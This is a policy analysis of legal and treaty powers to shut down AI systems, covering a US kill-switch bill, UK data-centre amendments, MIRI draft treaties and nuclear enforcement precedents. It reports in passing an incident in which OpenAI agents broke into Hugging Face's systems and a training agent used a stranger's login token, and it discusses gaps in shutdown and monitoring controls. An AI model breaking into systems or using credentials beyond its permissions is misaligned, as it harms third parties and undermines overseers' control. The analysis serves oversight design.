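Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After an incident, the Secretary could order any of these or some other proportionate action. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler controls, such as slowing a model down, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its abilities or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version.

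The list does not mention training. An order to "shut down" a system or the Secretary's general power to require proportionate action might cover a training run, but a company could dispute either reading. The bill also does not mention electricity or network cables, and the company would decide which machines to switch off.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. Preserving the weights would stop the company from destroying evidence and let it restore the service later. This falls well short of sequestration, because the weights would stay on the company's own disks and the bill does not forbid further copying.

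The Secretary would then have to use an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review to verify that the company had obeyed. This is one of the better parts of the bill, because an outside review might have found the checkpoint that OpenAI's staff overlooked in July.

The reporting deadline is weaker, because a company would have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident to tell the Secretary. If OpenAI's 15 days had started on 20 July, when its staff compared findings with Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 4 August. OpenAI shut down the last overlooked copy on 29 July, so the Secretary might have learned of the emergency only after it was over.

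A company that broke the law would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for disobeying the emergency provisions. For a company that only just met the $500 million threshold, 25 days of the maximum emergency penalty would equal a year's AI revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the same penalty would take about 15% of revenue, which it might find cheaper than switching off its main product. The Secretary could impose a penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

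The bill also excuses minor violations, and "a technical defect that results in a violation", if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. That is reasonable for a paperwork error, but it could also excuse a company whose kill switch failed when the Secretary ordered its use, as long as the switch was repaired within that time. No provision lets officials enter a data centre and turn the machines off themselves.

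### The British amendment on data centres

The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), proposed by Alex Sobel, would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State, a senior minister, "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems that it uses or deploys. The amendment says only that regulations "may" confer these powers, so a government could pass the law and never make the regulations.

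The bill that Sobel wanted to amend already extends cyber security rules to data centres. A government spokesperson told the bill committee in February that medium and large data centres serving other firms, and very large ones that a business runs for itself, would have to manage risks and report to the communications regulator Ofcom (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026)).

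Before ordering a shutdown, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of a relevant network or information system (roughly, one that essential services rely on) has been compromised, that an AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk". This means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

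The amendment would let the government act before a catastrophe if there is a reasonable likelihood of one. It would also cover a criminal who uses AI as a tool, because the system need not have acted autonomously. But something must already have gone wrong on a relevant network, so a minister could not close a data centre just because the model inside had alarming abilities.

The amendment's biggest gap comes from its definition of "used or deployed", which covers only systems that somebody has made available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to organisations that provide essential services. This excludes models that are still in training or that a company is testing privately. The definition also limits the minister's power over whole buildings, because an emergency counts only if a system of this kind contributed to it. If OpenAI had run its July test in Britain, the minister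 could not have acted against the unreleased model, even if it had attacked the National Health Service.

The duties on data centre operators are broader than the shutdown power because they apply to any data centre used to train, deploy or operate AI. Regulations would have to cover shutdown equipment, secure communication channels for the minister, regular emergency exercises, and a review with safety improvements before a site reopened. These may be the most useful parts of the proposal. A drill is a good way to find out in advance who controls each switch and how to contact them. The American bill has no equivalent, although CISA would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days.

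An operator that failed in these duties on equipment, channels, drills and reviews would commit an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that such an offence was happening, had happened or might be about to happen, regulations could allow officials to close the premises, turn systems off or take any other action needed to control the risk. The operator could then go to the High Court. Oddly, the amendment does not directly make it a crime to disobey a shutdown direction, so the regulations would probably have to add that.

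### From the Commons to the Lords

Seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent signed the amendment with Sobel. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists it among the new clauses that MPs discussed on 16 June. The Commons voted on three amendments that day and rejected one, on digital sovereignty, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill reached the House of Lords the next day without Sobel's clause.

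Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled a revised version in August. Kelly reported that he called the powers a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. His text, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), differs from Sobel's in three important ways.

The first change puts duties on companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale, as well as on data centre operators. At a site like Abilene, where several firms share control, that would cover the company most likely to know how to stop the model. Under the second change, a company or operator that failed in its duties could face a fine, and an individual could go to prison for up to two years. Sobel's version created the offence but set no punishment.

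The last change closes much of the gap for unreleased models. An emergency could now arise from any AI system "operating from data centres", even if the public had no access to it. But Clement-Jones did not widen the list of things the minister could shut down, which still has only data centres and AI systems deployed on a substantial scale. If an unreleased model caused the emergency, the minister could order the whole data centre to close but could not use the same power to stop only the model. Closing a shared data centre would also shut down unrelated systems, such as hospital records and payroll.

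The amendment went to a Grand Committee, where the Lords do not vote and a single objection blocks a change. By 4 September the committee's list of amendments still to be moved started at Clause 37, after where the shutdown clause would have gone. A week later the Cabinet Office publicly rejected the idea.

The government preferred two other kinds of power. One is the "vendor-related direction", which it proposed in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). If a supplier's product created a risk to national security, a minister could order an organisation that provides essential services to restrict, disable or remove the product, wherever in the world the supplier was. For example, a minister could make a British energy company stop using an American AI model, but the model would keep running for everyone else.

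The same list would extend the bill's existing national security directions to more companies, including suppliers of goods or services that essential activities depend on. A minister might try to use such a direction to shut down a data centre or a model. This would be an untested use of a general power, with no shutdown equipment or drills to support it.

On 19 October the government proposed another clause, this one about AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, said the clause would give very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers test their own models, with sanctions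 for those that refuse. The bill could cover a foreign developer if a British energy company or data centre used its model. Smith objected that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause, on 26 October, and that regulation might delay the American and Chinese models on which Britain depends.

Neither account of the October clause includes a power to shut anything down. The government seems to have chosen a right to inspect rather than a right to give orders. Inspection might have been more useful in July, since inspectors could have seen OpenAI's internal alerts.

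### California and the newer bills in Congress

Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight of AI companies and "advance the creation" of a kill switch. The order asks for recommendations. Five days later he named four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) describes two proposals under consideration. One would place independent assessors inside the leading AI companies, and the other would require those companies to develop an emergency shutoff for their models. If California adopted the second, it would still have to decide whether a state official could order the companies to use the shutoff.

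Two newer proposals in Congress focus on whether a company may release a model at all, and both would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast their models' abilities grew. Neither proposal was law by 4 December.

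Approval before release would come too late in a case like July's, in which the most destructive model had never been released. Evaluators inside the company might have seen the alerts in May and June, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

### Who may order what

In the table, "in force" means that the government can use the power today.

| Law or proposal | Who may order whom | Trigger | Possible order |
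|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls (in force) | Commerce Department to an AI company | An activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction | Obtain a licence; in June 2026, suspend access for all foreign nationals |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission to a model's provider | Necessary and appropriate; for risk measures, serious concern after an evaluation | Comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
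| UK Civil Contingencies Act (in force) | Ministers to almost anyone, through emergency regulations | Threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | Probably a shutdown of a site, for up to 30 days at a time |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (introduced July 2026) | Secretary of Homeland Security to a large AI company | One of four kinds of incident, outside structured testing | Stop inference, cut off users, suspend accounts or shut the system down |
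| UK amendment NC12 (not in the bill sent to the Lords) | Secretary of State to a data centre | Compromised network and catastrophic risk, involving an AI system available to the public or essential services | Shut down the data centre or the AI system |
| Lords version of NC12 (rejected by the government) | Secretary of State to a data centre or AI company | The same, but including unreleased systems that run in data centres | Shut down the data centre, or an AI system deployed on a substantial scale |
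| UK vendor-related directions (government amendment) | Secretary of State to an organisation that uses a product | National security risk from a supplier's product | Restrict, disable or remove the product |
| UK clause on AI (government amendment, October 2026) | Government to an AI developer | Broad discretion | Submit to inspection and testing |
| California executive order (September 2026) | Nobody yet | None yet | None yet; a duty to build a shutoff is under consideration |
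| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act (proposed) | A regulator in the Commerce Department to an AI company | A model that officials judge dangerous | Keep the model off the market; under the SAFE AI Act, also limit the growth of its abilities |

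## What shutdown powers would proposed AI treaties give an international body?

The two most detailed drafts of an AI treaty would let an international body pause the training of a model, or require AI chips to be switched off, in any member state. Governments and companies would normally switch off the chips. Neither draft has a clause for seizing or deleting a model's weights. Both aim mainly to stop companies from training dangerous new models, and would give the body much less power over a finished model that was attacking other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

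People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote both drafts. They expect superintelligent AI built with today's methods to cause human extinction, which is why the drafts are so severe. A government that doesn't share that belief could still want a way to stop a dangerous data centre abroad, but it might find the other provisions hard to accept.

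### The "Off Switch"

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) set out the underlying idea of an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide. Countries would build it without first having to agree on whether to use it. It could have several levels, from dealing with one rogue system to imposing a moratorium lasting decades.

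The paper lists the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possible authorities over the switch, but doesn't settle which would control it. Its research questions include how many false alarms to accept, and whether an American president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so. Another is how to prevent misuse, since a government might use the switch to grab power, hackers might break into it, and an AI system might use it to turn off other AI systems. Any kill switch raises these questions, but wrong answers would do far more damage if the switch worked worldwide.

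### Two drafts, two ways of voting

By November 2025, MIRI's researchers had written a full treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. Those two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, and a technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work.

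The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The commentary says its writers are "not well-versed in international law" and offers the text as an illustration.

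| Decision | November 2025 agreement | The book's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Let a medium-sized training run start | Inspectors from both the US and China, in writing | The agency; 30 days without a reply counts as approval unless it asks for more time |
| Pause a training run | The technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | The agency |
| Require chips to be powered off | The technical body, subject to the same veto | The agency |
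| Disable chips remotely | The council, by consensus, if the chips have the equipment | Not mentioned |
| Inspect a suspicious site at short notice | The council, by consensus | The council, by majority |
| Find that a state broke the treaty | The council, by consensus | The council, by majority |
| Attack a violator's data centre | Any member state, with a review afterwards | Any member state, with a review afterwards |

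The two drafts grant nearly the same powers, but their voting rules make those powers very different in practice. Eight countries could outvote the United States and China together under the book's treaty, while either of those two could block almost any decision under the November draft, including a finding that it had itself broken the agreement.

Scher and colleagues chose the smaller council because powerful countries will join only if the agreement serves their own security, and because a smaller group can change the rules faster. They are probably right about what the United States and China might sign. But the November draft is weakest in those two countries, where a shutdown power would matter most because most of the world's leading AI developers are there.

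### Pausing a training run

Article IV of both drafts limits the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. States would have to ban any run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would face no oversight. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times the upper limit. Existing models could stay in use, but any further training could not exceed 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

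The power to stop a run applies to the middle band. If monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the international body can order a pause to that run, or to a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to resume. The article doesn't define "worrisome", set a time limit, give the developer a route of appeal or specify who must stop the machines. Since every member state promises not to permit forbidden training on its territory, the order would presumably go through the national government to the company.

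The pause power would rarely matter at a very large data centre, because a permitted run would finish before inspectors could decide to pause it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the upper limit in just under three hours. At the same efficiency, the Abilene campus, with about ten times that capacity, would need 17 minutes. On 1,000 chips, a run could last up to 12 days, which leaves time to notice a problem and order a pause.

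The decision to approve a run is therefore more important than the power to pause it. Under the November draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and sign before a run can start, so either can prevent it. Once a run is under way, however, either country can veto an order to pause it. If a Chinese inspector signed for an American run and then changed their mind, the run would be paused only if the technical body ordered it and the United States did not veto the order.

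The Director-General could also stop training indirectly, by lowering the upper FLOP limit, which would outlaw many runs around the world at once. Both drafts let the Director-General change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change stands for 30 days without the council's approval. This is the fastest power in either text, although the November draft's general veto seems to apply to it too.

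### Gathering the chips and switching them off

Article V would put AI chips where inspectors could watch them. Within 120 days, each state would have to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and make sure it was at a site declared to the international body. Large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger building and use them remotely. States would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

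One reason for gathering the chips is to make them easier to disable. The drafts also ask states to avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated computers. This is meant to simplify inspection, but it would also protect people who rely on those other computers. An order to turn off the AI chips would be much less likely to affect patients if the hospital group described earlier kept its records at a separate site. Scher and colleagues concede that separating the machines may not be worth the trouble, because many data centres now house both kinds.

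The strongest shutdown power is in Article VII, on checking how chips are used. If the international body decides that its methods cannot give "sufficient assurance" that hardware is free of prohibited activity, the hardware "must be powered off", and inspectors or instruments must confirm that it stays off. This applies even if nobody has broken a rule. For example, if a new technique left the inspectors' instruments unable to distinguish training from ordinary service to customers, the body could require every affected site to shut down until it had a better test.

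The trigger is therefore much broader than the one in the American AI Kill Switch Act, which requires an incident to have occurred. The data centre bears the burden of proof, and its operator could lose its whole business because of a gap in the inspectors' technology. People who think one mistake could kill everyone would consider that a reasonable trade-off. A government that wanted only emergency powers would probably want a narrower clause.

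Under the November draft, chips might carry "remote deactivation capabilities" that the Executive Council could use without the operator's help when it was unable to verify compliance. This is the only provision in either text that would let an international body shut down chips directly, and using it would require both the United States and China to agree. Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip controls to need two to five more years of development, though refitting existing chips might take one or two years if authorities already knew where the chips were.

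Neither draft gives the body an express power to cut a data centre off from the internet. Article VII of the MIRI draft allows limits on the connections among chips, and between the chips and the data centre's own network. Training needs much faster internal links than inference, so slow cables can prevent a large training run while letting the site go on serving customers. Cutting the site off from the internet would stop it serving customers but barely slow training. The MIRI approach is well suited to enforcing a ban on training, but it would not stop an AI agent from sending commands to a hospital's computers, because that takes very little bandwidth.

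### What would happen to the weights

A developer whose training run was paused would keep its weights. States would have to give the international body checkpoints on request, including the finished model, but only so that it could monitor and test them. The November draft also forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from a training site. It leaves a future annex to set out how the body would receive a checkpoint without anyone carrying it off the site.

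Other articles allow something close to confiscation, but they concern hardware. After finding a violation, the council could require a state to give up AI hardware. A state leaving the treaty would have to move its large chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) out of its territory or make them permanently inoperable. That phrase might also cover weights, but the example the drafts give is chip-making equipment.

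The omission makes sense if the aim is to prevent dangerous models from existing. The drafts also treat many older models as impossible to recall, since their weights are already public. But seizing the chips would not be enough to stop a model trained in secret, because the developer could keep a copy of the weights and run it elsewhere, perhaps on equipment too small for the treaty to monitor.

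Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, slightly too little to hold Kimi K3. Nvidia's H200 chip calculates at the same speed as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory. A cluster of 16 H200s would count as 16 H100s, just within the unmonitored limit, and could hold the whole model. Limiting clusters by calculating speed is a sensible way to restrict training but does little to restrict copies of a finished model.

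### Acting against a persistent violator

A state that suspected another of cheating would first question that state, which under Article XI would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. The accuser could then ask the council for help, including a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a site that may be undeclared. The host state would have to open the site within 24 hours, although it would also have to approve the inspectors. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

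Article XII defines those actions, which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". A member state may take them without the council's permission against any country, inside or outside the treaty, if it has credible evidence that someone there is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules or is about to start. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the state must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

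Under the November draft, China would need American agreement to inspect a suspicious building in Texas, but it would not need anyone's agreement to attack the building. The last-resort rule is supposed to prevent such an attack, but if the United States had vetoed the inspection, China could argue that it had no other option left. The book's treaty handles this better, because a majority of the council could order the inspection over American objections.

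Scher and colleagues reply that states already take such action against weapons programmes, whether or not a treaty mentions it, and cite the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In their view, a written rule makes the threat clearer to a would-be violator and allows the treaty to limit when and how states use force. The point about clarity is fair, but the limits depend on the attacker's own judgement of the evidence. It is also hard to rely on a nuclear power's promise not to retaliate.

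They mention gentler alternatives but don't adopt them. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, so either could permanently disable the other's. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or the two powers could build their main data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the equipment if one of them left the treaty. Each arrangement would replace a missile strike with something closer to a shutdown order, but would also give a rival the means to cripple a large industry in peacetime.

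### Leaving enforcement to national regulators

Other proposals would set the rules by treaty and let each country enforce them. In a policy brief, ControlAI, the group behind the British kill-switch amendment, suggests that countries turn their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, into independent regulators. The regulators would license developers and prohibit dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself without permission.

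ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Under the plan, national regulators could shut down a training run or a whole project, revoke licences and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets, though they would presumably have to exclude a dangerous model's weights from the sale. Cloud providers would have to build shutdown mechanisms. These powers over companies are harsher and more specific than anything in the MIRI drafts, but national officials would give the orders.

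The "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" recommended in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would similarly leave the technical judgement to safety institutes and enforcement to member states. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the member states "should ensure its development is paused", according to an online summary, *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Each government would have to find a way to do this under its own law.

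National enforcement avoids the difficulty of making people obey a foreign body's orders, but it depends on regulators who can resist their own governments and industries. That would be hard in China, where agencies answer to the Communist Party and local officials gain from the growth of local companies. During China's 2013–2017 air pollution campaign, authorities in industrial provinces such as Hebei under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, and this changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province with a prized AI company might behave the same way. An American regulator could face similar pressure from an administration that wanted to stay ahead of China.

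China's civil nuclear industry suggests a partial answer. Its nuclear agencies are not independent of the Party, yet they work alongside international inspectors and have a good record. A treaty might do better to require competent regulators whose work outsiders can check than to require independent ones. The November draft goes further by placing American and Chinese inspectors at each other's sites and giving both governments all the information the technical body collects. This would make a cover-up harder, but it would not make a government act on what the inspectors found.

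Giving a company control of the off switch creates another weakness, because a cloud provider or developer loses money as soon as it turns a model off and so has a reason to wait for more evidence. A regulator could hold the switch instead, and companies could sue for damages if it shut down a model needlessly. The public would then bear the cost of a false alarm, which might make officials more careful but could also make them hesitate.

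### What the drafts would have done in July

If the November draft had come into force in June 2026, after OpenAI had trained the two models that broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could have kept running both because the treaty permits the use of existing models. Inspectors monitoring the chips would have seen permitted inference. The draft does not prohibit breaking into another company's computers, so neither the pause power nor the power-off rule would clearly have applied. The technical body could have tried to widen its definition of dangerous activity, but the United States could have vetoed the change.

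Article IV fits an earlier event better. On 13 May, an OpenAI agent that was still in training used a stranger's login token, the sort of "worrisome" behaviour that could justify a pause. But the training run was almost certainly far above the treaty's upper limit, so it would have been illegal from the start.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on training has a drawback. They argue that the world should stop before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, because controls on inference would have to be more invasive and might not work. In August 2025 they thought existing models didn't obviously need such controls. The July break-in makes that judgement look out of date, even though it was not a catastrophe. A treaty negotiated now would need an article on stopping models already in use.

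### Other objections and the replies

A body that tracks every large cluster of chips, approves training and monitors researchers could become a tool of repression. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They suggest shared control, narrow powers and openness as safeguards. Their comparison assumes that superintelligence is close. A reader who doubts this would think the proposal was sure to increase surveillance in order to prevent a speculative danger.

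The limits would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep holding models to the same level of ability, the treaty would have to lower its 16-chip limit to about five after one year and to less than one after three. The body would then be policing single chips, and eventually home computers. To avoid this, both drafts ban research that makes training more efficient. That ban may be the hardest part to enforce, because such research can require only a few people and ordinary equipment. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

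The drafts leave the chips in place, which some critics might think too gentle. A state that left the treaty could start a forbidden training run almost at once, whereas rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take a decade or more. The reply is that good monitoring and a credible threat of force should be enough, and that destroying the chips would also end the safe uses of AI. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and hand over its large clusters during that time. But a government that is leaving to build superintelligence has a strong incentive to keep them, and the only remedies under the drafts would then be sanctions or force.

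The most obvious objection is that the United States and China are unlikely to sign. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will was absent in 2025 and describe their text as a goal to work towards. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), a later, less demanding plan published in July called for a "verified slowdown" agreed by the two countries, under which companies would take perhaps a decade to approach superintelligence instead of a year.

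MIRI's own route to a treaty also starts with small steps. In the first stages, the American and Chinese governments would make joint declarations, open secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, and tell each other about very large training runs. Binding limits and the power to switch off chips would come only at the fourth stage. The secure channels could be useful before then, because an American official who urgently wanted a Chinese data centre stopped would at least know whom to contact.

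## Has an international body ever stopped a facility or removed its materials?

International bodies have removed dangerous materials from several countries, but they have very rarely stopped a facility that both its owner and its government wanted to keep running. The clearest exception is Iraq, which had just lost a war. The closest legal model for an order to a private company is a case in which the European Commission placed outside administrators in a nuclear fuel plant but did not halt production.

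### The fuel plant at Lingen

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, has overseen civil nuclear material in its member states since 1958. Its founders gave the Commission powers over nuclear companies as well as over governments. Under Article 83 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Commission can impose four sanctions on a company that breaks the rules, in rising order of severity:

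- a warning;
- the loss of benefits such as financial or technical assistance;
- up to four months under administrators whom the Commission and the national government choose together;
- the withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear materials.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, has no comparable power over companies. It can report a violation to governments and the UN Security Council, which then decide what to do. *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)* (Kilb, 2015) compares the Commission's position to its role in EU competition law, where it can also penalise firms directly.

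The Commission used the third sanction in 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), which made reactor fuel at Lingen in north-west Germany. On 8 May, workers left a pallet of containers holding about 147 kilograms of enriched uranium next to the store for empty containers and forgot about it. Three days later another employee assumed the containers were empty, replaced their radioactivity labels and put them on a lorry. The containers were then flown from Luxembourg to Seattle as ordinary freight. Staff at ANF's US parent company in Richland found the uranium on 15 May during a routine radiation check, before anyone at the German plant had noticed it was missing.

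ANF told the European Commission the next day. In its *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), the Commission accepted that nobody had intended to divert the uranium, and noted that the plant's stocks matched its books to within about 0.1%. It still considered a warning too weak, because the plant had no second check to catch this kind of mistake. The administrators could see every document, enter every office and give "any instructions whatsoever" to managers and staff, but their task covered only the plant's nuclear accounting and related safeguards.

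Germany agreed to the appointments in a letter of 15 August, according to the European Commission (1990). The administrators started work on 21 August, 97 days after ANF had reported the mistake.

ANF challenged the sanction in the EU's Court of Justice on 6 October. Under Article 83, an appeal suspends a sanction unless the Court orders its immediate enforcement. The Commission asked for such an order in November, and the Court granted it in its *Order of the Court* (1990) on 7 December, two weeks before the administrators were due to leave. The delay did little harm because ANF said it did not oppose letting them finish. A less cooperative company could have used the appeal to keep the administrators out for two of their four months. The same rule in an AI treaty would let a developer keep a dangerous model running during an appeal.

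The final ruling came on 21 January 1993, two years after the administrators had left. ANF argued that the export was an accident, that the breach was already over and that the sanction was disproportionate. The judges rejected all three arguments (Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, *The changing landscape of non-proliferation and the EU*, 2019). They held that any company's breach of these rules was serious, and that a sanction could serve to prevent future breaches. ANF's cooperation afterwards did not excuse it. An AI company could expect a similar answer if it argued that a model had escaped by mistake and was now back under control.

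The Commission has been more lenient in other cases. In 1997 the Spanish company Enusa shipped about 82 kilograms of uranium to the United States in supposedly empty containers, and nobody noticed for a month. In its *Commission Decision of 12 December 1997* (1997), the European Commission only warned Enusa, partly because the company's written procedures would have prevented the error if staff had followed them. The contrast with Lingen suggests that Article 83 leaves officials a lot of discretion.

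A case from Dounreay in Scotland comes closer to a shutdown. In November 1991 a stock check at a uranium recovery plant found an unacceptable gap between the books and the material on site, and the operator, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, itself halted the plant. The European Commission reasoned in its *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) that an idle plant posed no immediate danger, and issued a warning. It also required the operator to report on its repairs at least two weeks before restarting, and on how the new accounts were working within a month afterwards. The operator had the technical knowledge to stop the plant safely, and the Commission set terms for restarting it. A similar division of work would suit a data centre.

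The European Commission still uses Article 83. Its *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021* warned a Portuguese research centre about poor accounting. But the Commission appears never to have used its strongest sanction, the withdrawal of materials. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority notes that the Commission also does not apply Article 80, which would let it require companies to deposit surplus fissile material in a supervised store.

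Euratom's most useful precedent for an AI emergency is its procedure for enforcing inspections. If a company refuses to admit inspectors, the Commission normally asks the president of the Court of Justice for an order. If delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. The procedure covers only entry to a site, but a treaty could apply it to stop orders.

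### Iraq after the Gulf War

The UN Security Council took a much harsher approach to Iraq in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April after an American-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It also had to place all material usable in nuclear weapons under the IAEA's "exclusive control, for custody and removal". Later that year, in Resolution 707, the Council determined that Iraq no longer owned the material due for removal. These terms go further than sequestering a model's weights, which need not end the developer's ownership.

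The Council backed the demands with an embargo. Other countries could not import Iraqi goods, including oil, until the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament.

Iraq still obstructed the inspectors. Its first nuclear declaration, on 27 April, covered only material the IAEA already knew about and left out several plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Iraqi personnel fired warning shots during one confrontation over uranium enrichment equipment. The IAEA reported that Iraq did not hand over critical information about its foreign suppliers until October 1993.

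Taking away the known material was slow even though the IAEA had monitored it before the war. The IAEA removed the unused reactor fuel under a contract with the Soviet atomic energy ministry. This fuel contained 11.3 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. The used fuel was harder to remove because it was intensely radioactive and needed heavy shielding. According to the IAEA's *The Implementation of Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1993), the agency wrote to governments with nuclear weapons in November 1992 asking for help, and only Russia made an offer. The IAEA and Russia signed a contract in June 1993. Iraq prepared the site and supplied labour and equipment, including an 80-ton crane.

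The first consignment of used fuel left in December 1993, and the last flew to Russia on 12 February 1994, The Independent reported. The operation cost $25 million, according to the United Nations' *U.N. Completes Removal Of Nuclear Material From Iraq* (1994). It ended 34 months after the resolution was adopted, even though the Council had about as much legal authority as an international body can have. The IAEA had no aircraft, reprocessing plant or permanent store of its own. An AI inspectorate with the right to remove chips would also need trucks, warehouses and people who knew how to dismantle the racks.

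By the time inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the IAEA had accounted for all the nuclear material important to the country's weapons programme and had destroyed, removed or disabled the means of making more, according to a summary published by the Acronym Institute.

Inspectors in Iraq also had to deal with equipment that has both civilian and military uses. IAEA teams had sealed computer-controlled machine tools at several factories, suspecting that Iraq should have declared them as useful for a nuclear programme, which Iraq disputed. When specialists examined 148 of the machines in spring 1993, they found that 144 did not meet the technical threshold for declaration, and reserved judgement on the other four. An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake with chips, and sealing them would cost a data centre's operator and customers much more than it cost an Iraqi workshop.

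### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons during its civil war. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syrian government targets in response. Russia, Syria's main ally, negotiated an alternative to the strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and on 27 September the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces that treaty, adopted a timetable for destroying the arsenal. The Security Council made the plan binding the same day in Resolution 2118.

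Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It destroyed the essential equipment at its declared production sites by the deadline of 1 November, and OPCW inspectors checked the work. Syrian forces packed the chemicals and drove them to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian ships collected them. The first load left on 7 January 2014, after the deadline for removing the most dangerous chemicals had passed, and the last left on 23 June. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed most of the rest.

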